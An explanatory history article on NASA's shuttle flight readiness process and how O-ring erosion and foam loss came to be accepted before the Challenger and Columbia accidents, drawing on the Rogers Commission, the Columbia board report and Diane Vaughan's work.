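# Overruled engineering dissent in the Challenger and Columbia shuttle decisions

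## How was NASA supposed to decide whether a shuttle was safe to fly?

NASA, the American space agency, used the reusable Space Shuttle to carry crews into orbit from 1981 to 2011. It lost two shuttles, and engineers had raised concerns before each loss. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster motors, advised against launching Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. Their managers reversed the advice within hours, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds into flight. In January 2003, engineers asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit because a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Managers did not obtain the pictures, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February. Each accident killed all seven people aboard.

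Most of the record comes from two official inquiries. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, published its *Report to the President* in 1986. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its *Report Volume I* in 2003. Both inquiries closely examined NASA's normal process for clearing a shuttle to fly, and the two decisions are hard to follow without understanding that process.

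### The vehicle and the two failures

A shuttle on the launch pad had three main parts. One was the orbiter, a winged craft about as large as a mid-size airliner, which carried the crew and landed on a runway. Its aluminium skin had to stay below 350 degrees Fahrenheit (177°C) during re-entry, which could heat the front edges of the wings to 2,750 degrees (1,510°C). About 30,000 ceramic tiles covered much of the craft, and carbon composite panels protected the nose and the front edges of the wings.

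The orbiter's engines drew liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen from the external tank, a 154-foot cylinder that NASA discarded on every flight. Foam on the outside of the tank kept the propellants cold and kept ice from building up, since falling ice could damage the orbiter. Machines sprayed on most of this foam in a layer an inch or two thick. Workers built up and hand-shaped thicker pieces, called bipod ramps, at the forward attachment between the tank and the orbiter.

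Two solid rocket boosters, one on each side of the tank, supplied about 80 percent of the thrust at lift-off and burned for two minutes. During that time, the crew had no survivable way to abort, so NASA had to settle any doubt about the boosters before ignition. Thiokol shipped each motor from Utah by rail in four segments, which workers in Florida stacked and pinned together. At each joint, the rim of one steel segment fitted into a slot in the next, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, had to keep the burning gas inside.

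On Challenger, the lowest of these joints on the right booster leaked. Cameras recorded a puff of grey smoke there less than a second after lift-off, a sign that the rings had not fully sealed. The smoke soon stopped. At about 59 seconds a flame appeared at the same place and struck the external tank, and within six seconds the tank was leaking hydrogen. Then the lower strut holding the booster tore loose, the booster swung into the tank, the tank came apart, and aerodynamic forces broke up the orbiter. The Rogers Commission found no evidence that any other part of the shuttle had contributed. The air near the pad that morning was 36°F (2°C), 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any earlier launch.

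Columbia was also damaged during launch, but the orbiter flew with the damage for sixteen days. About 82 seconds after lift-off, a piece of the left bipod ramp broke off and hit the carbon panels on the leading edge of the left wing, opening a breach. During re-entry, superheated air entered the breach and melted the aluminium structure behind it until the wing failed, sixteen minutes before the planned touchdown.

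### Four levels and a chain of signatures

NASA divided responsibility for the shuttle among three field centres. Johnson Space Center in Houston managed the orbiter, which Rockwell International built. Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the main engines, the external tank (built by Martin Marietta) and the boosters, including Thiokol's motors. Kennedy Space Center in Florida assembled and launched the shuttle. Marshall was therefore Thiokol's customer, and concerns raised by Thiokol's engineers in Utah would normally go through Marshall before reaching the people who made the final decision.

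Those people sat at the top of a ladder of four management levels, and the Flight Readiness Review climbed it from the bottom.

| Level | Who held it in January 1986 | Part in the Flight Readiness Review |
|---|---|---|
| IV | The contractors; Joseph Kilminster signed for Thiokol | Certified in writing that their hardware was ready |
| III | NASA project managers, such as Lawrence Mulloy for the boosters at Marshall; the centre director at Kennedy | Took the contractors' certificates; Kennedy checked the launch facilities |
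| II | Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, at Johnson | Took each project's endorsement that building, testing and checkout were complete |
| I | Jesse Moore, Associate Administrator for Space Flight, at headquarters | Chaired the final review, about two weeks before launch |

For Challenger's last mission, 51-L, the procedure ran on schedule. Moore called the review on 13 December 1985, Kilminster signed the booster certificate on 9 January, and the Level I meeting took place on 15 January. On 23 January Moore issued a directive that 51-L was ready to fly once the remaining open items were closed. According to a NASA chart in the Rogers Commission's hearing record, a review had to cover every change to the lists of critical parts and hazards, departures from specification, and unplanned work still open. The Rogers Commission found that the booster joints did not come up on 15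 January, although those requirements seem broad enough to include a seal with a record of damage.

This process was weak because each level depended on what the level below chose to report. Moore could question the problems in the charts but had little means of discovering others.

At Marshall, Mulloy reported to Stanley Reinartz, who ran the centre's shuttle projects and reported to Aldrich in Houston on launch matters. Reinartz also kept William Lucas, the director of Marshall, informed. Lucas was powerful at the centre and received his own briefing after its readiness review, but he was not in the chain that decided whether to launch. Telling Lucas about a problem could feel like raising it at the highest level, but it did not bring the problem to Aldrich or Moore.

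The burden of proof was understood to be on the contractors. They came to a review to show that their hardware was ready, and the reviewers looked for flaws in their case. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly in its dealings with Marshall. John Peller, his counterpart at Rockwell, likewise said that NASA normally asked for proof that it was safe to go. Under the normal rule, then, a contractor who did not know whether something would work had enough reason to recommend holding the launch.

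### What the labels meant

NASA did not expect every part to be perfect. It had specific terms for known problems, and much of the argument over both accidents depends on what those terms meant.

Criticality 1 marked a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. Criticality 1R (R for redundancy) covered parts that had a backup. The booster joint was first rated 1R because the second O-ring was expected to hold if the first failed. Tests then convinced Marshall's managers that the joint opened slightly as pressure rose in the motor, enough that the second ring might not seal. In December 1982, Marshall changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1.

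The change created a problem because programme rules required nearly every subsystem to survive a single failure and still bring the mission to a safe end, and a joint that depended on one ring did not comply. NASA therefore used a *waiver*, formal permission to fly although a requirement is not met. The Rogers Commission recounts that Levels I and II approved it in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Waivers were not unusual. Mission 51-L needed an unrelated one because the loaded orbiter exceeded the weight limit for an emergency landing.

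Under Marshall's practice, a serious unresolved problem led to a *launch constraint*, which held up later launches until engineers had fixed the problem or given sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next vehicle. In the summer of 1985, Thiokol took apart a booster nozzle joint from flight 51-B and found that the primary O-ring had never sealed and that gas had eroded the secondary one. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, but he also had the authority to waive it, and did so for 51-L and each of the six flights before it.

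Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew of the constraint or the waivers. One chapter of the commission's report cites a NASA requirement that launch constraints go to Level II, but another concludes that no system required all levels of management to consider them. Most likely, NASA had the rule, but nothing in the readiness reviews would stop a launch when a project manager failed to follow it.

*Launch commit criteria* set limits for conditions on launch day, which the launch team checked during the countdown. Some limits were firm and others were advisory. The limits on weather at sea, where ships would recover the spent boosters, were advisory, so managers had to discuss a breach but could still launch. No criterion covered the temperature of the booster joints.

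After a flight, NASA could label a problem an *In-Flight Anomaly*, which meant that a named NASA organisation had to resolve it, or show it to be harmless, before the next launch. NASA applied this label on STS-7, in June 1983, when the left bipod ramp lost a piece of foam measuring 19 by 12 inches. The orbiter project then closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the damaged tiles. The Columbia board found that the readiness papers for the next flight did not mention correcting the cause, which was foam coming off the tank. The process also depended on someone applying the label. Marshall's booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich's office received no anomaly reports about it.

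NASA called a problem "in-family" if it had seen, analysed and understood the problem before. Anything new or outside the expected range was "out of family". Over the years, NASA came to treat foam strikes as in-family, although the original design requirements had prohibited the tank from shedding foam.

NASA also used two labels that sound alike but make different claims. An *accepted risk* was a threat that NASA understood, could not entirely remove, and chose to tolerate because the circumstances behind it were unlikely to recur. *No safety-of-flight issue* meant that the matter posed no threat to crew or vehicle. NASA applied both labels to the foam loss on STS-50 in June 1992, when a piece about 26 by 10 inches came off the external tank's bipod ramp and inspectors found the largest patch of tile damage in the shuttle's history to that point. The Integration Office at Johnson called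 the damage an accepted flight risk, while the tank project at Marshall closed its own anomaly by stating that foam loss was not a flight or safety issue. These conclusions contradicted each other, and nothing in the process forced the two offices to agree before the next launch. The accepted-risk label was also hard to justify, because this was already the third known loss from the same ramp.

The labels "in-family," "accepted risk" and "no safety-of-flight issue" all imply that somebody understands the problem. When Columbia was lost, NASA was still studying why the foam came off, so it was doubtful that anyone understood that problem. A reviewer who saw one of these labels on a chart would reasonably assume the problem was understood and move on to the next item.

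### The last two days, and the flight itself

The Level I review took place two weeks before launch, so NASA needed someone to take responsibility after it. The Mission Management Team did this from 48 hours before launch until the crew had left the orbiter after landing, supporting Moore and Aldrich throughout. A day before each scheduled launch, it held a meeting known as L-1 to close out unfinished work, discuss new or continuing anomalies and look at the weather. Senior managers encouraged people to report anything that came up between meetings.

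Before Challenger's launch, the team did much of this work as designed. It called off the 27 January launch attempt because crosswinds at the emergency-return runway exceeded the limit. It met again at two that afternoon, when the forecast was for about eleven hours of temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit (around −6°C). Members discussed how the cold would affect the launch pad's drains, safety showers and fire suppression system, and arranged to switch on heaters in the orbiter. Nobody mentioned the O-rings. The team decided to continue the countdown and asked its members to call if a problem arose.

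The same team had a harder job once a shuttle was in orbit, because a manager with doubts could no longer stop the countdown and wait. Learning more about a problem required someone to request an inspection or analysis and someone else to approve it. The team judged what it heard in the terms used at the readiness reviews. For Columbia, its members had to decide whether a foam strike was a safety-of-flight issue, a few months after managers had formally accepted a rationale that flying with foam loss was safe.

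### What had changed by 2003

NASA kept the Flight Readiness Review and the Mission Management Team after the Challenger accident, but moved control of the shuttle programme. Control went from Johnson to headquarters after 1986, partly to reduce the power of the field centres, and returned to Johnson in 1996. By the time of Columbia's last flight, the programme manager at Johnson, Ron Dittemore, chaired the Program Requirements Control Board, which among other things decided whether to classify an event as an In-Flight Anomaly.

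The larger change came in 1996, when NASA handed most of the day-to-day preparation and operation of the shuttle to a single prime contractor, United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Rockwell and Lockheed Martin. Boeing bought Rockwell's space business the same year and took over its share. The makers of the external tank, the booster motors and the main engines kept separate contracts under Marshall. Many NASA employees stopped checking individual jobs and instead reviewed the contractor's processes and data, which the agency described as a move from "oversight" to "insight".

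NASA moved to a single prime contractor to save money as the shuttle's budget shrank. The Columbia board thought that this restructuring had made the organisation more complex and left working relationships ambiguous, and that the resulting turbulence repeatedly affected decisions before and during the flight. An engineer worried about a damaged wing in 2003 might work for NASA at Johnson, for United Space Alliance, or for Boeing, which was United Space Alliance's subcontractor. Engineers at each had a different route to the Mission Management Team.

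## How did O-ring damage and foam loss come to be accepted?

The shuttle's designers did not intend hot gas to reach an O-ring or foam to strike an orbiter. NASA and its contractors came to accept both over several years, flight by flight, mostly while following the review process. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group gradually comes to treat departures from its own standards as acceptable because nothing bad has followed.

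Each time the process repeats, engineers see a signal of danger, such as a burnt seal, analyse it and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The shuttle flies and returns safely. The damage from that flight now counts as normal, so it takes something worse to cause alarm the next time. When Vaughan later compared the two accidents, she found that experts had "defined risk away by repeatedly normalizing technical anomalies" before each. Nobody has to break a rule for this to happen, which is partly why she disputes explanations of Challenger based on misconduct.

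The Columbia board made the same diagnosis in *History As Cause*, the chapter of its 2003 report that compares the accidents. Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, as the NASA history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be from an independent source. Checking whether the flight records fit the pattern is a better test.

### A joint that opened under pressure

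Thiokol based its joint on that of the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with an excellent record, but changed the design significantly. In the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring segments fitted tightly together and kept most of the hot gas away from the joint's single O-ring. Thiokol filled the space between its segments with putty and relied on the O-rings to hold the pressure. At ignition, the gas was supposed to push the putty inward and compress the air ahead of it, and the compressed air would press the primary ring into the gap it had to seal. If this worked, hot gas would never touch the ring.

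In 1977 Thiokol filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. The case held, but the two sides of the joint bent away from each other, the opposite of what the designers had predicted. This movement, called *joint rotation*, opened the gap at the primary ring by as much as 0.052 inches. According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's 1986 report, Thiokol's engineers did not expect joint rotation to cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests of it.

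Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed. In October 1977 he reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended redesigning the joint. He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief, John Miller, signed. Miller warned in January 1978 of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure", and in January 1979 he called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. Ray also took the data to two O-ring manufacturers. Officials at one, Precision Rubber Products, said the gap was larger than any in their experience and suggested considering another type of seal, but nobody changed the O-ring design.

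In 1980 a NASA review committee asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including motor firings with the propellant at 40 to 90°F (4 to 32°C). NASA replied that the tests already done or planned were enough. That November it listed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that the second ring was a true backup. But in the same entry, NASA wrote that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in 1986, told the commission's investigators that he would have classified a joint with that description as Criticality 1.

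Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray was right, and the rating changed to Criticality 1 that December. The new rating meant that the second ring should no longer be relied on, but many of the people involved still believed in it. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the case for flying with one dependable ring, included a test result suggesting that the second ring would stay in place. Glynn Lunney, then the programme manager, approved the waiver believing that the backup would fail only when the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, thought the same. The official list did not include this qualification. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver at headquarters, recalled that people thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had".

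The working belief no longer matched the formal record, which listed the loss of one ring as a failure that could destroy the shuttle. Whenever the first ring came back damaged, managers could still reassure themselves that there was a second.

### How burnt O-rings became normal

Inspectors found the first burnt O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Hot gas had eroded the primary O-ring in a *field joint*, a joint assembled at the launch site, to a depth of 0.053 inches. The erosion did not come up in the readiness reviews for the next flight.

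*Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, traces how reviews handled reports of O-ring damage. The table gives the deepest erosion on selected flights and what Mulloy or his colleagues said at the next headquarters review that could have considered it. The nozzle joint connects the nozzle to the motor case. Blow-by is hot gas passing an O-ring before the ring seals, which leaves soot behind the ring. From 1984 to 1986, NASA gave its missions codes such as 41-B.

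| Flight | Damage found afterwards | What headquarters heard at the next review |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches, field joint | Nothing |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 0.040 inches, field joint; 0.039 inches, nozzle joint | Further erosion was possible and acceptable |
| 41-C, April 1984 | 0.034 inches, nozzle joint | Nothing |
| 41-D, August 1984 | 0.046 inches, nozzle joint; first blow-by | The erosion was "allowable" |
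| 51-C, January 1985 | 0.038 inches, field joint; blow-by in four joints | Acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inches, nozzle joint; secondary ring also eroded | The problem was "closed" |
| 51-I, August 1985 | 0.064 inches, nozzle joint | "Within experience base" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | 0.039 inches, nozzle joint; blow-by | There were no flight anomalies |

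The damage to the field joints did not steadily worsen as the language used to describe it became more relaxed. The first case of erosion in a field joint was also the deepest before Challenger's last flight. Anyone who plotted only the depth could have believed the problem was stable.

The analysis used to call O-ring erosion "acceptable" dates from March 1984, after flight 41-B. Thiokol believed that holes in the putty were focusing jets of hot gas on the rings, and it calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the pressure in the motor. On this basis Marshall recorded that erosion did not restrict future launches. The tested damage exceeded the worst predicted damage by 0.005 inches, less than 6 percent. Mulloy later told the commission that tests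 had shown a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, more than twice the worst field-joint erosion seen in flight. The commission's staff director pointed out that the readiness reviews had relied on the smaller margin.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked this approach in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report. Officials had spoken of a "safety factor of three" because the erosion on 51-C went only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through. Even if the bridge stays up, its engineers cannot claim a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. He also doubted the formula for predicting erosion. Part of it came from a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and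 some data points lay at twice or half the fitted value, so erosion twice as deep as predicted was quite possible.

Some people in the programme had asked for more than a calculation. In March 1984 George Morefield, chief engineer at United Space Boosters, told Mulloy that the Titan had flown more than a thousand of its joints without a failure, but that he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. He recommended a panel to reconsider the putty. In April NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, ordered a review of the joints, but did not require it to finish before the next flight. The shuttle kept flying in the meantime, and Thiokol delivered its full answer in August 1985.

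One of NASA's safety checks was probably making the damage worse. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings to see whether they leaked. At low pressure the putty could hold the air in and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure, but the higher pressure blew more holes in the putty. When technicians tested the nozzle joints at 50 pounds per square inch, 12 percent of flights had damaged or sooty nozzle rings. The share rose to 56 percent at 100 pounds and 88 percent at 200. NASA also changed putty in the summer of 1983, so the test pressure may not explain all of the increase. Still, Mulloy agreed under questioning that the leak check was one cause of the holes, and that the holes were the main cause of the erosion.

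The pattern of accepting O-ring damage came closest to ending after 51-C, which launched in January 1985 with its joints at 53°F (12°C). Gas had passed the primary rings in two field joints and heated a secondary ring for the first time. Mulloy urgently asked Thiokol for a full history of O-ring damage. Thiokol supplied it and warned that cold made blow-by more likely, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". The O-ring briefing was 18 pages long at Marshall but had been cut to a single summary chart by the time it reached headquarters on 21 February. The chart did not mention temperature and still relied on redundancy, although NASA had formally decided more than two years earlier that the joint had none.

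### A launch constraint that stopped no launch

In June 1985, Thiokol opened the left nozzle joint from flight 51-B and found that the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. The calculation was for a ring that seals first and is then hit by a jet of gas. This ring had never sealed, so gas had flowed around it for longer and eroded more rubber. Mulloy told the commission that this was something "we certainly did not understand".

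Marshall found an explanation within days. The nozzle's leak check had used only 100 pounds of pressure, so the putty could have hidden a ring that was bad from the start. Testing later nozzles at 200 pounds would expose such a ring. On 2 July, Mulloy presented the problem to headquarters as closed. He offered the higher test pressure as the remedy and, for the first time, argued for accepting erosion of a secondary ring.

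The explanation was plausible, and the field joints already had the stronger test, but this did not show that the model was sound. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint was suspect too. He answered with the same explanation about the leak check. Marshall imposed its July 1985 launch constraint because of the nozzle joint and placed no similar constraint on the field joints, one of which later failed and destroyed Challenger. Mulloy thought this was because erosion of a secondary ring was new, whereas until then every damaged primary ring had still sealed.

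Mulloy took the constraint to mean that each readiness review had to consider whether the latest damage lay within past experience, not that launches had to stop. When William Rogers asked him, "Do you mean think about it?", Mulloy said that he meant presenting data. In practice, the constraint was waived for six consecutive flights before 51-L. The commission could find no readiness briefing that mentioned the constraint or the waivers, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of them.

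Mulloy maintained that everyone had known about the O-ring problem. The commission rejected this in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, another chapter of its report, finding that he had not conveyed the seriousness of the concern to headquarters in the readiness reviews. Mulloy was right, though, that headquarters knew about the erosion. On 19 August 1985, managers from Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters in detail on every known case. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and asked for faster work on a solution, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought the history in that briefing was enough to require a fix before the next launch. Poor communication therefore explains only part of the failure, because headquarters had heard much of the bad news and still accepted the conclusion that it was safe to fly.

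By late 1985, managers were judging O-ring erosion against past damage rather than against the design. Erosion "within experience base" needed little discussion, and each flight added to that experience. Thiokol's engineers were by then writing memos with increasing alarm, and a small task force was testing new designs, but the shuttle kept flying with the old joint.

In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close items that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer working on the O-rings, drew up a request to close the erosion problem, though the task force had not solved it. When Rogers asked him why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and his colleague Lawrence Wear said that they had rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, staff at Marshall entered the problem in the tracking system as closed.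 Mulloy called that entry an error and said that because of it, nobody raised the problem as an open launch constraint when 51-L came up for review.

### Foam damage as a repair job

The rules on foam were stricter and clearer. NASA's specifications required that the external tank shed no debris from its critical zone, apart from the thin layer that normally wears away in the heat of ascent. The orbiter's heat protection had to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-ounce weight dropped one inch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had damaged the orbiter on every flight. After the first flight, in 1981, technicians replaced more than 300 tiles, and engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing Columbia to fly if they had known how much debris the tank would shed.

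Orbiters returned with an average of 143 marks in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. Technicians could repair these before the next launch, and people at NASA increasingly spoke of foam as a "turnaround" issue, a matter of time and labour between flights. Aldrich even used foam to show the Rogers Commission how well the programme managed risk. He described large pieces coming off several tanks and a careful discussion of how much damage technicians could repair.

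The most serious warning came from another kind of debris, which struck Atlantis about 85 seconds after the launch of STS-27R in December 1988. Mission Control had the crew inspect the orbiter the next day with a camera on its robotic arm, and the commander, Robert Gibson, thought it looked as though it had been blasted with a shotgun. After landing, inspectors counted 707 marks and found one tile missing. The bare patch happened to lie over a thick aluminium plate that covered an antenna. Gibson told the Columbia board that without that plate, the heat might have burned through the skin.

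The debris that hit STS-27R had most likely come from the protective coating on a booster's nose cap. NASA changed the coating and closed the anomaly, which was reasonable for that source. But the flight had also shown that debris could nearly destroy an orbiter, and this applied to foam as well. The investigation team recommended looking for design improvements that would remove sources of debris or limit the damage. According to the Columbia board's history, the foam kept falling and NASA kept closing the problem in different ways.

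| Flight | What happened | How NASA treated it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | First known foam loss from the bipod ramp | Closed after repairs to the orbiter |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Second known ramp loss; 111 hits on the underside | Closed; engineers blamed trapped gas and made vent holes |
| STS-35, December 1990 | Foam missing from about ten areas of the tank | "Not a safety-of-flight concern" |
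| STS-42, January 1992 | Two large divots in the tank's foam | Next shuttle flew before NASA closed the anomaly |
| STS-50, June 1992 | Third known ramp loss | One office accepted the risk; another saw no safety issue |
| STS-56 and STS-58, 1993 | More foam loss | "In-family" |
| STS-87, November 1997 | 109 marks larger than an inch | "Out-of-family", then reduced to an "acceptable level" |
| STS-112, October 2002 | Ramp foam hit a booster | No anomaly; the tank project received an "action" |

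Another warning came from STS-45 in March 1992, when Atlantis returned with two gouges in a carbon panel on the front edge of its right wing. The larger measured 1.9 by 1.6 inches. NASA closed the case as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris", although its safety office was still expressing concern two days before the next launch. Laboratory tests later found fragments of manufactured metal in the panel but did not establish their source. The gouges showed that something could hit and damage the part of the wing that later failed on Columbia, though they do not prove that foam could break such a panel.

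The board described a "pattern of acceptance" that tolerated foam problems without enough engineering justification. After STS-87, engineers traced the unusual damage partly to a new chemical used to make the machine-sprayed foam, and they tried thinner foam and more vent holes over nine flights. These changes brought the shedding back to its earlier level, and managers closed the problem even though that level still broke the original rule. Engineers had added the vent holes because of a theory about trapped gas, which tests after the Columbia accident contradicted.

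NASA had a rough estimate of the risk from tile failure. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck calculated that tile failure would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 missions, and that debris accounted for some 40 percent of that risk. They also found that 15 percent of the tile area accounted for about 85 percent of the risk, so NASA could have concentrated on those areas. NASA praised the study, but the Columbia board thought the agency had never made full use of the results.

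NASA had another chance to examine foam loss after STS-112 in October 2002. Thirty-three seconds after launch, a piece of the left bipod ramp measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off and tore the insulation on a ring joining the tank to a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended treating the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, but Ron Dittemore's Program Requirements Control Board decided not to. It asked the tank project to find the cause by 5 December, several weeks after the planned launch of the next mission, STS-113. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

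NASA had classified every earlier bipod foam loss it noticed as an In-Flight Anomaly. It had missed two, on STS-52 in 1992 and STS-62 in 1994, which were found when the Columbia board asked for a review of old images. For the loss on STS-112, NASA assigned an "action" instead of declaring an anomaly. The readiness review for Columbia's mission, STS-107, would have had to discuss an open anomaly but not an open action, and the documents for that review do not mention the foam.

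### The case for flying STS-113

On 31 October 2002, Jerry Smelser, who managed the external tank project, presented the reasons for flying STS-113. He stated in his slides that foam had never been a "safety of flight" issue and that more than 100 tanks had flown with only three documented cases of significant loss from a bipod ramp. No orbiter had suffered dangerous damage from foam in 112 flights. The design and the process had not changed, experienced workers had built the ramps, and the chance of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". He concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk".

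Two of these statements were false, because NASA had changed the ramp's design since the flights Smelser cited. Even if true, they would have offered little reassurance, because a design that has shed foam will presumably shed it again if nobody changes it. The same objection applies to the workers' skill, since they had built the ramp that had just broken apart. And a risk no higher than before is reassuring only if the earlier risk was low enough, which no one had established.

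The headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the next tank would not lose foam from the same area, based on 61 flights going back to the last ramp loss it knew of. It seems to have reasoned roughly that one loss in 61 flights is 1.6 percent a flight, and that counting the left and right ramps as equal chances makes it one in 122, or 0.8 percent. That leaves slightly more than a 99 percent chance of no loss.

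The Columbia board called this calculation of the foam-loss rate "sleight-of-hand". Starting the count after the last known loss excluded the losses on STS-7, STS-32R and STS-50. Including the right ramp halved the rate, although no one had ever seen it lose foam. The calculation also treated every flight without usable pictures as a flight without foam loss, although a ramp could come off unnoticed on a night launch or with the wrong camera.

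After the accident, the board counted seven foam losses from the left ramp in the 72 flights with good enough images, a rate of 9.7 percent per flight. If the rate is constant and flights are independent, the chance of at least one loss in ten flights is 1 − (65/72)¹⁰, or about 64 percent. With the safety office's figure, it would be less than 10 percent.

Some of this is hindsight, since the seven known foam losses include Columbia's and two that NASA had overlooked. But NASA knew about four in October 2002, including the one on STS-112. With 71 earlier flights that had usable images, the rate was already nearly 6 percent, well above 1 percent. At that rate, the chance of another foam loss in ten flights is about 44 percent. Six of the seven losses did no fatal damage, which is why foam loss seemed tolerable.

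The head of safety at headquarters questioned Smelser's presentation, and the participants agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk", a more candid label than "not a safety-of-flight issue". But no one changed the tank, updated the hazard report or delayed the flight. The space station schedule, including a crew waiting to come home, gave managers a reason not to delay. Linda Ham, who would chair the Mission Management Team during Columbia's flight, attended the review with Dittemore, and neither objected. On 21 January 2003, while Columbia was in orbit, Ham wrote to Dittemore that the rationale for flying "was lousy then and still is".

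### How risky did people think the shuttle was?

Feynman reported in 1986 that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher risk and managers the lower. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA had argued that, because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

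He compared the claim with the record of solid rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Excluding the early failures of new designs might bring the rate to 1 in 50, and special care might bring it to slightly better than 1 in 100. Estimates for the shuttle's main engines divided less neatly between engineers and managers. NASA's management put the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000 and Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300, but engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. An outside consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines well, but working for the manufacturer may have made them more optimistic.

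The actual loss rate was closer to the pessimists' estimates. By the end of Columbia's last flight, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57.

The 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were weaker evidence of safety than managers may have supposed. If the true risk of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, there was still a 79 percent chance that all 24 would be safe. Such a record is good evidence against a risk of 1 in 5, but it can hardly distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000. Most of the useful information therefore came from the burnt O-rings, which were signs of trouble short of disaster.

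Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people respond to near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, students, NASA staff and space contractors judged a manager who had skipped checks before launching an uncrewed spacecraft. All read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings: the mission succeeded, it failed because of a design flaw, or the flaw appeared and the spacecraft survived by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose spacecraft failed.

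In a further experiment, people ran a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive it through a dangerous storm. Some learned of near misses in which the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. The storm felt less dangerous to them, and they were more willing to drive than people without that history, even though the stated chance of damage was the same.

These results support one step in Vaughan's account, that a safe return makes the next risk look smaller, but NASA's situation was different. The people driving the rover knew the odds, so earlier escapes should not have affected their choice. NASA's managers did not know the odds, so a safe flight gave them some evidence about the risk. Their mistake was to give that evidence too much weight and to treat the damage as part of the success.

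### What the concept does not predict

The concept of normalization of deviance can't be used to predict which accepted problem will cause a disaster, or when. Feynman found that standards for the main engines had slipped much as those for the boosters had. The original rule limited a part's time in service to half the time that sample parts had run without failure. But NASA ended up allowing one set of turbine blades to run for 1,375 seconds at full power, the time at which inspectors had found the first cracks. It then stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke, and treated cracking as a maintenance matter, as it later did foam damage. The engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Someone who knew Vaughan's concept in 1985 could have found slipping standards for both the engines and the boosters and still had no way to tell that the boosters would fail first.

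Some parts of an organisation can keep their standards while others let theirs slip. Feynman thought highly of how NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and any error it found led to a search for the cause. It had found only about six. Some managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the programme, which is the same reasoning from past success that weakened standards elsewhere. NASA had so far kept the tests. In the related sensor system, however, it was still flying a temperature sensor that had been failing for 18 months.

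The concept also gives no way to tell whether accepting a problem was reasonable. The shuttle could not have flown if NASA had grounded it for every unexpected mark, and some of the problems NASA accepted were probably harmless. A more useful test is whether engineers understood a problem well enough to predict what they would see next. The O-ring model failed that test on 51-B, when erosion reached almost twice the model's maximum. The vent-hole theory failed it whenever a vented tank lost foam for reasons the theory did not cover. In both cases NASA had grounds to reopen the question before an accident.

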